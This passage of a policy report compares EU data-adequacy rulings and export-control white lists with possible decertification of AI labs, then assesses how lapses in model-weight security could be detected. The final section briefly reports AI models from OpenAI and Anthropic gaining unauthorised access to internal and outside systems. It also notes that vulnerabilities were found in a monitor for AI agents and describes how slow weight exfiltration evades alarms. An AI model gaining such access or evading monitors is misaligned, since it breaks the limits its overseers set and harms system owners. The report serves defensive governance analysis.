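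It is less certain how far the change repaired the defects. The review court is an improvement on the Ombudsperson because its decisions bind intelligence agencies and its judges have some protection against dismissal. However, Congress did not put it into law, and noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, objects in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that a president can change the order at any moment. The oversight board that lost its Democratic members was also one of the safeguards the General Court relied on, according to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*. The repair seems to have been substantial on paper in 2023, but it depended on later presidents leaving it alone, and outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies collect less data.

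The rulings also punished the wrong party. Companies lost access because of what US intelligence agencies could do, and could regain it only by persuading the US government to change its rules. A club of allied states would have the same problem if it cut off a country's AI companies because one of that country's ministries had poor security.

### The charge of double standards

American critics object that the EU demands more of foreign intelligence agencies than of its own members' agencies. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and no French or German agency has to pass an adequacy review before data can flow into its country.

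The CJEU has applied similar principles within the EU. In Schrems I, it borrowed its test from a 2014 judgment that struck down the EU's law on storing telephone and internet records. In October 2020, three months after Schrems II, it ruled in *La Quadrature du Net* that member states generally cannot make telecoms companies store everyone's communications records, though it allowed exceptions for serious threats to national security.

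Another reply is that European agencies answer to the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU. In *Big Brother Watch* (2021), that court found that Britain's bulk interception lacked adequate safeguards, including independent approval at the outset. Latombe relies on that case in his appeal. If the General Court's ruling stands, the EU will in one respect require less of the United States than the human rights court requires of Britain.

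These replies answer only part of the objection. EU law does not cover surveillance that a member state's agency carries out without requiring anything of a company. Governments have also resisted the rulings that do apply to them, and in 2021 France's highest administrative court let the country keep most of its system for storing communications records. Most importantly, a member state that breaks EU law may face court orders and fines, but unlike a country outside the EU, it does not lose free access to data from the other members. A US-led club for AI security would invite the same complaint if it could cut off its allies but no one could cut off the United States.

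### Contracts as a substitute

More than 5,000 businesses were relying on Privacy Shield when it ended, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU Court Issues Landmark Ruling on Transfer of Personal Data* (2020). Most data kept flowing because companies could use standard contractual clauses instead. These are Commission-approved terms in which the foreign recipient promises to protect the data to EU standards. In a 2019 survey by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, 88 per cent of respondents who transferred data out of the EU already used the clauses, and 60 per cent used Privacy Shield.

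The clauses did not solve the underlying problem, since a contract between two companies cannot bind an American intelligence agency. The CJEU upheld them in Schrems II on the condition that companies check the recipient country's law first and stop the transfers if the recipient cannot comply with them. If the recipient reports that its country's law prevents it from complying, it must return or destroy the data it has received. In principle, companies subject to Section 702 could not use the clauses to avoid the ruling.

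In practice, companies had years to adjust. The Irish regulator did not order Facebook's parent company, Meta, to stop its transfers until May 2023, when it also fined the company €1.2 billion. Meta had about five months to comply, and the Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework before that deadline. As far as the public record shows, Facebook never had to stop the transfers that Schrems had complained about ten years earlier.

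Direct measurements of what companies lost in 2015 and 2020 are scarce. In the best-known estimate, the New Economics Foundation and University College London calculated in 2020 what British firms would spend on contracts, legal advice and other compliance work if the UK did not get an adequacy decision after Brexit. The cost was about £3,000 for a very small firm and £163,000 for a large one, or £1 billion to £1.6 billion in total. This is a minor expense for a large company, so losing adequacy is a much weaker threat than losing the data altogether. European companies also have to pay for new contracts, so the EU bears part of the cost of any withdrawal.

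The Data Privacy Framework had just over 3,700 participants in November 2026, fewer than its predecessor had when it ended. Some companies may have concluded that contracts are safer than an arrangement the courts keep striking down. If so, each ruling has made the access that the EU can threaten to withdraw slightly less valuable.

### The Commission's reluctance

The Commission appears never to have repealed or suspended an adequacy decision on its own initiative because a country's protection had become too weak. In January 2024 it finished reviewing eleven older decisions, including those for Argentina, Canada, Israel and Switzerland, and kept them all. It also kept both American arrangements until the CJEU struck them down. In July 2018 the European Parliament called on the Commission to suspend Privacy Shield unless the United States complied fully by September, but the Commission did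 not suspend it.

The Commission has had some success with smaller demands. The United States left the Ombudsperson's post without a permanent holder for about two years. In December 2018 the Commission set a deadline of 28 February 2019 for a nomination and said it would otherwise consider taking measures. The White House announced a nominee in January. Like FedRAMP's inbox test, the demand was clear and easy to meet. Meeting it did not give the Ombudsperson any more power over the intelligence agencies.

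A more serious test began on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President can dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. The Commission's 2023 decision treated the FTC as an independent regulator and, by noyb's count, relied on it in 259 places. In a letter of 31 July, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus, 2026), the chair of the board of European data protection authorities pointed out that the 2023 decision expressly says the President can remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That statement is no longer true. The board asked the Commission to assess the consequences.

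By late November the Commission was still assessing them. Duball reports that Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, told a conference that the Commission would continue to defend the system. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework for the US government, saw no "practical impact", because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and other bodies resolve most complaints before they reach it. Both points are reasonable, but they do not answer the legal objection. Article 45 requires the Commission to consider whether a country has an independent supervisor, and a regulator can have all the powers it needs but be unwilling to use them against the President's allies.

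Verfassungsblog suggests that the President could, without Congress, issue an order protecting the independence of the part of the FTC that handles European data, as Executive Order 14086 does for the review court. The Commission could presumably demand this with a deadline, as it did over the Ombudsperson. But WSGR Data Advisor's *SCOTUS Ruling Calls Into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026) says the Commission is unlikely to suspend or repeal its decision "in the current geopolitical context", and American officials can reach the same conclusion.

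### What the court adds

The CJEU can withdraw access when the Commission is reluctant to, because the court does not have to negotiate with Washington afterwards or answer for the disruption to trade. This makes the threat of withdrawal much more credible. The court also cannot choose when to act, because it has to answer once a national court refers a question. In Schrems I, it said that judges should review adequacy decisions strictly because so many people's rights were at stake.

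The main disadvantage is delay. Schrems II came seven years after Schrems's original complaint, which would be far too slow for protecting model weights. The process also depends on someone willing to sue who has enough evidence to make a case. Without Snowden's disclosures, Schrems would have had little. A lab's security failures would probably be just as secret, so a court supervising an AI club would need its own inspectors or protected whistleblowers.

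Courts are also poorly suited to graduated sanctions. The CJEU could uphold Privacy Shield or strike it down, but it could not put the United States on a corrective action plan. The judges may have found it easier to strike down Privacy Shield because contracts and legal exceptions would still allow essential data transfers. They might hesitate more if a ruling would immediately disconnect an ally's hospitals or power grid from an AI model. A workable compromise might let a court or independent regulator decide whether a member has breached the standard and let political leaders choose the penalty, with penalties starting automatically if they do nothing.

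### Britain's expiry date

The EU found another way around the Commission's reluctance when it approved the United Kingdom in June 2021. Britain had just left the EU and was free to change its data protection law, so the Commission put an expiry date in an adequacy decision for the first time. Access would end after four years unless the Commission made a new finding of adequacy.

Under an ordinary adequacy decision, access continues unless someone shows that the country's protection has become inadequate. If the decision has an expiry date, access ends unless the Commission examines the country's law again and publicly defends a renewal. Annual export licences work in a similar way.

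Britain was still passing a new data law as the June 2025 deadline approached, so the Commission extended its decision by six months to see the final version. In December 2025 it renewed the decision until 27 December 2031, a term two years longer than the original.

The expiry date may still have influenced British law. Ministers repeatedly said they wanted to reform data protection without losing adequacy, and the law Parliament passed in 2025 was milder than some earlier proposals. But a change of government in 2024 also contributed to the milder law, and Britain would have wanted to keep its access even without an expiry date. One renewal is therefore weak evidence that expiry dates improve conduct, though it does show that they force a review.

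A member that knows the date can also prepare for the review and relax afterwards. Six years would be far too long for access to model weights, since labs would release several generations of models between reviews. A term of a few months would suit a model the club runs centrally, but its expiry, like any other cut-off, could not recover weights a member already holds.

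## Export-control white lists: removals and their measured effects on trade

Exporters normally need a government licence to ship products with both civilian and military uses, such as chip-making equipment and some industrial chemicals. A white list names countries or firms that may receive these goods with few or no individual licences, much as an adequacy decision lets companies send data abroad without arranging a separate legal basis for each transfer.

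Two removals are well documented. Japan removed South Korea from its export-control white list in 2019, and economists have used customs records to measure how trade changed afterwards. In 2025 the United States removed several foreign-owned chip plants in China from a list of approved sites.

### How a list replaces licences

For an individual licence, a Japanese exporter must tell the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) who will use the goods and what their specifications are for each contract. A bulk licence covers many shipments, but the most convenient kind, the general bulk licence, is only for exports to white-list countries. According to METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order* (2023), exports to those countries are also exempt from "catch-all" control, which can require a licence even for an unlisted product if it could help someone make weapons.

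Removal from the list is much milder than a ban. After Japan removed South Korea, exporters with strict internal controls could still use another bulk licence for nearly everything they sold there, according to CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan’s Application of Export Controls* (2019). CISTEC is a Japanese non-governmental export-control body, and its paper defends Japan's decision.

A country list relies on another government to stop buyers from misusing or reselling the goods. The American validated end-user programme, which dates from 2007, instead allows named foreign sites to receive specified US-controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. Officials consider whether an applicant has done only civilian work and has complied with US export controls, according to rules published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2013), the US Commerce Department's export-licensing agency.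 Approved sites must use the goods only for authorised purposes, keep records and let US officials inspect them (text reproduced by CustomsMobile).

A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides which sites qualify. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, it can add a site only by unanimous vote but can remove one by majority vote. An agency that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a more senior committee. Making removal easier than admission is sensible for a security arrangement, but the procedure does not require the committee to find that a site did anything wrong before removing it.

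### Japan's case against South Korea

On 1 July 2019 METI announced two separate measures. From 4 July, exporters needed individual licences to send South Korea three chemicals used in making chips and screens: hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. Japan would also remove South Korea from its white list. The cabinet approved the removal on 2 August, and it took effect on 28 August, leaving 26 countries on the list, according to EY's *Japan announces stringent licensing procedures for exports to Korea* (2019). BSS/AFP (2019) reported that South Korea was the first country ever removed.

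METI said that "inappropriate" incidents had occurred but would not describe them because, it said, they concerned individual companies' business. It also complained that South Korea's control system had weaknesses and that the two governments had stopped discussing them. According to The Phnom Penh Post, their officials had held regular talks until June 2016.

CISTEC tried to work out from public information what the incidents might have been. South Korea had uncovered 156 illegal exports of sensitive goods since 2015, 70 of them involving items related to chemical or biological weapons. Korean chip makers had also sent about 4,000 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride to their Chinese factories in 2018. The South Korean government had licensed those shipments, but CISTEC argues that goods exported from Japan for use in South Korea could not be sent on to China without Japan's permission.

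This evidence shows that Japan had plausible reasons for concern, but it doesn't show that METI acted because of them. The 156 cases could count in South Korea's favour, since its own authorities caught the offenders. Similarly, an AI lab that looks hard for breaches and reports them could appear less secure than one that doesn't look. A club would need to treat self-reported breaches differently from those that inspectors find.

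South Korea said Japan was retaliating for a 2018 ruling in which the Korean Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan considered the matter settled by a 1965 treaty. On the day the removal took effect, METI denied that it was "trade retaliation" and said Japan was simply ending preferential treatment.

In response, the Korean government announced in August that it would end GSOMIA, the agreement under which the two countries had exchanged military intelligence since 2016. On 11 September it challenged the controls on the three chemicals at the World Trade Organization (WTO), but not its removal from the white list. A week later it took Japan off its own white list. In November, under American pressure, it suspended its decision to end GSOMIA hours before the agreement was due to expire. METI insisted that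 export licensing and military intelligence were separate matters, but a state removed from one arrangement may retaliate in another where it has more to withhold.

### Effects on trade in the three chemicals

The Japan Times (2019) reported that Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 83.7 per cent by volume between June and July 2019. South Korea was still on the white list in July, so the individual licences must explain most of the fall.

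Simple comparisons of one month with another can mislead, however, because demand for chips also changes. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, with monthly customs data from January 2018 to May 2021. It compares the change in the affected trade with changes in similar trade that the policy did not affect. In simplified form:

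**Effect = (change in hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea − change in hydrogen fluoride exports elsewhere) − (change in other exports to South Korea − change in other exports elsewhere)**

The first bracket removes anything that affected hydrogen fluoride worldwide, and the second removes anything that affected South Korea's imports from Japan generally. The "other exports" are chemicals in the same broad customs categories. Makioka and Zhang measured changes in logarithms and estimated an effect of −3.44 for the third quarter of 2019. Since e⁻³·⁴⁴ is about 0.032, exports were 96.8 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been.

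To check that the fall was not due to chance, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time pretending that the controls had applied to some other product or country. The actual fall was well outside the usual range of these placebo results.

| Chemical | Use | Japan's share of Korean imports by value, 2018 | Effect on Japanese exports to South Korea, third quarter of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
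| Hydrogen fluoride | Etching and cleaning chips | 32% | Down 96.8% |
| Photoresist | Printing circuit patterns on chips | 88% | No clear change |
| Fluorinated polyimide | Flexible displays | 21% | No clear change |

South Korea depended most on Japan for photoresist, yet that trade barely changed. The controls covered photoresist for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips. This type made up less than 1 per cent of the customs category by quantity, so a large effect on it might not show in the total. METI also began allowing three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales in December 2019.

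Licensing delays help explain why hydrogen fluoride did so much worse. By November 2019, METI had approved photoresist exports in about 30 to 40 days, but the two approvals for hydrogen fluoride gas had taken 50 to 90 days, according to CISTEC, and applications for the liquid were still pending. Kwon reports in *Japan's Exports of Hydrogen Fluoride to Korea Soared 838 Times* that exports recovered to 794 tonnes in December, 838 times the previous month's total. That was still only about a quarter of the 2018 monthly average.

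The decline in exports persisted. Makioka and Zhang (2023), in an earlier version of their paper, estimated that the controls reduced the value of hydrogen fluoride exports to Korea by 87.9 per cent on average through May 2021, and the quantity by 97.5 per cent. These estimates may be somewhat too large because the method uses other countries as a baseline, and Japanese producers diverted sales to those countries, including 94.6 per cent more to the United States. But this diversion could hardly account for a collapse on this scale.

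#### What the white-list removal did

Neither version of the study measures the effect of the white-list removal. If the removal had reduced all Japanese exports to South Korea by 5 per cent, the second bracket in the formula would have subtracted that fall.

Other evidence suggests the effect was small. *The Impact of the U.S.-China Conflict and the Strengthening of Export Controls* (Hayakawa, Ito and colleagues, 2022) examined Japan's exports to all countries from 2017 to 2021 and found no significant general effect when Japan introduced or tightened controls. Hydrogen fluoride exported to South Korea was the exception. Two weeks after the removal, the Korean trade ministry said Japan had changed the system without tightening controls, according to press reports that CISTEC cites. Asia Economy reported that the change still made trade less convenient, because suppliers needed either individual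 permits or an approved internal compliance programme.

Removal from the list therefore seems to have mattered much less than the licensing decisions that followed. A government could publicly remove an ally from a list of trusted AI partners and change very little. Delaying a licence the ally needs could have more effect, even if the ally stayed on the list.

### How South Korea found other suppliers

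Makioka and Zhang found that South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride hardly changed relative to imports of other products, because purchases from Taiwan and the United States rose. Those purchases had been growing before July 2019, so the controls may not explain all of the increase. Some Japanese hydrogen fluoride may also have reached South Korea through the United States.

Imports of photoresist from Belgium rose more than tenfold in value in the third quarter of 2019. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests buyers had switched to the expensive type that Japan was controlling. Samsung reportedly bought it from a Belgian joint venture partly owned by JSR, a Japanese company. The controls may have moved some of a Japanese firm's business outside Japanese licensing.

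Korean companies also produced more at home. According to Asia Economy's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game*, the chemical firms Soulbrain and Ram Technology developed domestic supplies. In *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026) used the accounts of listed Korean firms and found that those able to make the controlled materials expanded their factories and increased their sales, but did not spend more on research. These firms probably already knew how to make the materials but had lacked customers willing to change suppliers. The researchers also found no evidence that government subsidies increased research, though firms' profits improved.

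In this case, the outside option in the compliance model improved within months of a threat because other producers existed and the technical gap was small. An ally cut off from a frontier AI model might adapt just as fast if a nearly equal open-weight model were available, but much more slowly if it had to train its own.

The damage to Korean industry as a whole is less certain. Makioka and Zhang estimate that imports of chip-making equipment from the Netherlands and Germany fell by more than 97 per cent in the third quarter of 2019, and suggest that firms paused purchases because they lacked the chemicals. But the average Dutch machine cost about $17 million in 2018, so a few postponed deliveries could greatly change a quarter's total. In October 2019 the Korean government said it had no reports of actual damage to production.

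Japan's direct losses were also small. South Korea had bought about $73 million of Japanese hydrogen fluoride in 2018, and Japan's total exports of the chemical did not fall significantly. The larger risk was diplomatic, since the trade dispute nearly ended an intelligence agreement between the two countries, which both worry about North Korea.

### Four years to restoration

Japan and South Korea held talks, as Japan had requested, in December 2019 and March 2020. In 2020 South Korea revised its trade law to strengthen its catch-all controls and enlarged its export-control staff. Decertification is supposed to produce changes like these, but Japan did not restore South Korea's status, and South Korea resumed the WTO case it had suspended.

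Relations improved only after there was progress on the wartime dispute. On 6 March 2023 the Korean government announced that a Korean foundation would compensate the victims. Ten days later Japan agreed to relax the chemical controls, and South Korea agreed to withdraw its WTO complaint. The new licensing rules took effect on 23 March, according to METI's *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice* (2023). Jeong's *S.Korea to return to Japan's preferential trade partner list in July* (2023) reported that South Korea put Japan back on its list in April. Japan did the same for South Korea on 21 July.

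A political settlement restored South Korea's access in under five months, after three years in which reform alone had not. That makes the Korean account of Japan's motives more convincing, although Japan's security complaint had some basis. Two weeks before the restoration, the ministries signed a memorandum providing for further talks, according to METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023). Japan probably had a real concern that it would have handled quietly if relations had been better. Because Japan never published what South Korea had to fix, outsiders could not tell when the fixes were complete.

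### The chip plants in China

Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory-chip makers, have large factories in China that need American equipment. When the United States restricted sales of such equipment to China in October 2022, it gave both companies temporary waivers. The following year it replaced the waivers with broader validated end-user status (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023) presented this as cooperation with South Korea.

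The Bureau reversed the decision less than two years later. It published a rule on 2 September 2025 that removed Samsung's site, SK Hynix's site and a plant in Dalian from the list, effective 31 December. SK Hynix had bought the Dalian plant from Intel, but the rule still called it Intel Semiconductor. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, lost the same status for its Nanjing site on 31 December, although the rule did not mention it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

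The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), the formal notice in the Federal Register, cites no breach by any of the three listed sites, such as a failed inspection, diverted equipment or a missing record. The only explanation it gives is that the committee "determined to remove" them. The Bureau did not have to invite comments first. The notice offers no corrective action plan because there was nothing to correct, which makes this a revocation rather than a decertification.

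#### The government's reasons

In its press release *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the programme put American companies at a disadvantage because no US-owned chip plant in China had the same privilege. The Bureau said it would license what the foreign-owned plants needed for their existing operations, but did not intend to license expansion or better technology.

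Part of this is a reasonable security argument, because a factory can follow every rule and still add to China's chip-making capacity, and its engineers can take their experience to a Chinese competitor. Inspectors can check whether the factory uses its equipment only for approved work, but that doesn't settle whether the United States should want it to grow. Individual licences let officials consider each new machine separately.

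But "loophole" is an odd name for a privilege that the same agency had deliberately granted after a national security review. The argument about fair competition also has nothing to do with how well the sites protected what they received. A government may properly change its mind about what to share, but if it does so by removing members from a security list, members will find it harder to believe that good security keeps them on it.

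The Bureau expected the removals to generate 1,000 more licence applications a year and estimated the paperwork at 495 hours, or about half an hour per application. That estimate excludes the cost to a factory of waiting for an answer. Japan's experience may be a poor guide to that cost, because Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that US permission is more costly to obtain than Japanese permission. They found that American restrictions on Huawei significantly reduced Japanese exports of related products.

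#### Annual licences

At the end of 2025, the US government approved annual licences that let the Korean companies and TSMC bring equipment into their Chinese plants during 2026. This prevented the feared interruption, but the companies' access was weaker because they had to apply again for the next year.

Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both companies are staying in China and increasing equipment spending at their plants there through 2027, even as their access to Western tools becomes less predictable. (NAND is the type of memory used for long-term storage.) Strong demand from AI data centres is one reason, but a company that may lose access to tools next year also has reason to buy what it can now. An AI lab that expected to lose access to a shared model might likewise extract as much from it as possible beforehand.

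The upgrades also make it unclear how strictly the Bureau is keeping to its statement that it would not license better technology. Samsung says it is modernising its plant in close contact with Washington, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026), a Russian summary of a Reuters report. Either officials are applying the policy flexibly or the companies have found improvements that it allows.

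SK Hynix has meanwhile made its funding of a planned NAND factory in the United States conditional on a licence to install more equipment in unused space at Dalian, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *World's most valuable memory chip maker to US* (2026), which also relays Reuters reporting. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) puts another possible SK Hynix investment, in New York, at $45 billion. A supplier that can offer investments this large may gain more from negotiating than from satisfying inspectors.

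### Open-ended status and annual renewal

Access under an annual licence ends unless officials renew it, as it does under Britain's adequacy decision, which has an expiry date. Careless members may therefore find it harder to avoid scrutiny than they would with open-ended status. But even careful members risk losing access each year, because officials can refuse renewal over tariffs, investment or an unrelated diplomatic quarrel.

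The compliance model shows when the second effect outweighs the first. The table reuses the model's values for detection and discounting, and the other figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Chance of expulsion once caught | Yearly chance of losing access for political reasons | How much access must be worth, relative to the cost of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 20% | 0% | 2.1 times |
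| Annual | 50% | 0% | 1.4 times |
| Annual | 50% | 10% | 1.9 times |
| Annual | 50% | 20% | 2.6 times |

On these numbers, annual renewal gives members a stronger reason to comply than open-ended status does, until its political risk reaches about 13 per cent a year. Above that, open-ended status works better, even though it lets more offenders stay. Open-ended status also carries political risk, as the 2025 removals showed, so a fair comparison must count that risk under both systems.

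Uncertainty about licence renewal is more costly for long-term investments. A chip plant needs equipment, spare parts and software for many years, but a bank or board deciding whether to pay for them can rely on only the current year's licence. An ally asked to build a secure data centre, at RAND's SL4 for example, in exchange for access to a model would face the same problem, because it would have to spend most of the money before the first renewal.

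Ending a site's status can also leave the club with less information about that site. Validated end-users agree to inspections and record-keeping in return for their status. Unless the annual licences repeat those conditions, the United States gets more paperwork about each shipment but loses some of its right to check what happens inside the factory.

A club could keep the useful part of annual renewal by publishing the security test in advance and automatically renewing any member that passes. Governments would still want the power to end access for policy reasons, but they could use a separate procedure with a longer notice period. The chip companies received 120 days' notice, which was enough time to apply for licences but not to move a factory.

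## How well a lapse in model-weight security can be detected

A club can decertify a lab only if it has evidence that the lab has failed the standard. FedRAMP's evidence against the ten providers was that they had not answered its emails. But most of the evidence about how well a lab guards its weights is inside the lab, and outsiders mainly see what the lab chooses to publish.

A lapse is much easier to detect than a theft. A missing control usually stays missing until somebody fixes it, so an inspector can still find the gap months later. A theft may be over in days and leave every control looking the same. A club that waits for proof of theft will therefore punish very few members and will act too late.

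### What the leading labs claim

Google DeepMind comes closest to using RAND's scale. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a security level for each dangerous capability a model might have. "Security level 2+" is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google adopts only RAND's goals, not its lists of example controls. It can also accept a lower level than the framework recommends if it judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers do for similar models. Matching other developers makes some sense, because extra protection achieves little if an equally capable model is easy to steal elsewhere, but if every lab reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

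Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes ASL-3, a level on the company's own scale, as protecting weights against most non-state attackers, including criminal gangs and corporate spies. The level excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The last group includes anyone, however unsophisticated, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. According to Anthropic (2026), the company widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025; before then, it had covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3.

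OpenAI describes its security mostly through certificates. The security chapter of its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, multi-person approval for access to weights, and outside tests, but names no RAND level. OpenAI holds an ISO 27001 certificate, which shows that a company has a system for managing security risks. It also undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, which test whether a company's chosen controls worked over a period. Neither the certificate nor the audits show which attackers the weights could withstand. OpenAI was rewriting another safety document, the Preparedness Framework, in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

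| Lab | Stated aim | Rough equivalent on RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Level 2+ for models that could greatly help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation; level 3 for those that substantially speed up AI research; level 4 for those that can automate it | SL2 to SL4, in goals only |
| Anthropic | ASL-3 | Between SL2 and SL3, because SL3 covers insiders |
| OpenAI | Recognised certificates and layered controls | Unclear |

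The equivalents for Anthropic and OpenAI are this report's own estimates. No lab in the table claims SL5. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic wrote in August that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. Labs set higher goals for the industry as a whole than for themselves. The AI blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations name SL4. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its earlier commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

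Newer standards go somewhat further than the labs' promises. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers should name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from METR, a research group that tests AI models, draws mainly on that code and sets RAND's SL3 as the minimum security goal.

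#### Who checks

Anthropic publishes more about its defences than most companies would. It lists ten controls, such as limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems and a rule that a second employee must approve access to weights. But according to ai.rud.is, the August edition withheld caveats about six controls without identifying which six. Withholding the caveats is sensible because they could help a thief, but readers therefore cannot tell which controls work as described.

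An outside reviewer with private access could detect a lapse in weight security. The trust that oversees Anthropic can request such a review, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August edition of the company's report. METR reviewed the February report's chapter on automated research, and *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the chapter relies substantially on non-public evidence. METR's review shows that a lab can let outsiders see sensitive evidence and publish their judgement, although it did not cover weight security.

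### The record of self-attestation

The labs may be describing their security accurately. In other industries, though, organisations that vouched for themselves often turned out to be wrong.

The Pentagon's 2019 audit covered contractors that held sensitive but unclassified information and had to meet 110 security requirements. The inspector general reported deficiencies at nine contractors, including missing multifactor authentication, weak passwords, unfixed known vulnerabilities, and poor tracking of security incidents. The audit showed that contracting offices had no reliable way to find out what share of all contractors were failing. It could not measure that share either, because the auditors did not choose their sample at random.

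A later case shows how far a company's self-reported score can be from the true one. In January 2021 the defence contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 on the Pentagon's cybersecurity scale, which runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case, which a whistleblower had started. The first score may have been an honest mistake, but the company then knew about the error for eleven months before correcting it, so that delay was not a failure of detection.

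The Pentagon has been phasing in independent assessments of its contractors' security since November 2025. Many new contracts involving sensitive information require a certificate from an outside assessor from November 2026. The certificate lasts three years, and a senior company official affirms each year that the company still meets the requirements. Contractors choose and pay their assessors, as FedRAMP's providers do, so the change reduces reliance on self-attestation but does not end it.

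The US health department had similar results when it audited 166 health-care providers, insurers and data processors, along with 41 of their contractors, in 2016 and 2017. It checked 63 of the 166 on data security, and only 14 per cent of those had substantially met the requirement to analyse the risks to their electronic records. Among the contractors, 17 per cent had. The law had required these organisations to do the analysis for years.

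The health department's inspector general found in 2024 that the department's audits had checked only 8 of 180 requirements, and none of the physical or technical safeguards. A hospital could have passed without anyone checking its locks or encryption. An AI club's "independent audits" could be just as superficial.

### What different checks can find

**Audits** compare a lab's documents and systems with a list of requirements. They are good at finding a missing control or an account still open for a former employee, if the auditors look in the right place. In its February report, Anthropic overlooked the platforms on which outside contractors rate its models' answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors had about 133 million exchanges on those platforms without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of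 what they would have caught, so an auditor who sampled those records would have found nothing wrong. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. The failure did not involve weights, but a lab could turn off the alarm on its weight store in the same way.

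In a **penetration test**, a lab pays friendly hackers to try to break in. A break-in proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt proves much less. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The SL5 draft standard assumes 1,000 attackers working for years. Even in two years, they would put in more than 3,000 times as much work as ten testers would in three weeks (about 0.6 person-years). Labs can narrow the gap by giving testers inside information and AI tools. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would use its models to probe its defences.

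Incident reports contain only what somebody noticed. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, but it had already been open for weeks. The contractors could use the models but did not reach the weights. The security company Mandiant reported that 57 per cent of the organisations whose intrusions it investigated in 2024 also learned of them from outsiders.

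The intruder may also be the lab's own model. OpenAI's models broke into parts of its internal research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it had not noticed at the time, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The office of US Rep. Casar has since asked whether Anthropic can affirm that there were no others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announces plans for METR to review the incidents independently.

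**Whistleblowers** can reveal that managers knew about a problem and left it alone, which the other methods usually miss. They are most useful for exposing false statements, as in the MORSECORP case. They cannot report a theft that no employee has noticed, and a small security team may have nobody willing to risk their career.

A club would need all four, but not every regime that Mitch and colleagues outline has them. Their government-run option combines audits and inspections with government penetration tests and whistleblower protection. The industry-led certification body, which is most like a club of labs, relies on incident reports, vulnerability scans and periodic outside audits. The option that depends most on decertification would therefore have fewer ways to detect which labs should lose certification.

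### Why a silent copy may leave no trace

A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so the lab can only look for signs of the copying, such as an unusual login or a large transfer of data out of the building.

Both signs can be hard to detect. Labs load their weights onto many servers every day, and an intruder with a valid employee's credentials may look like any other authorised user. A thief can also copy the data slowly. Moving one terabyte over 90 days requires about 0.13 megabytes a second, roughly an eighth of the one-megabyte cap in the earlier example. An alarm triggered by sudden large transfers might never go off. If the lab deletes its logs after 30 days, investigators who start looking in the fourth month will find records of only the end of the theft.

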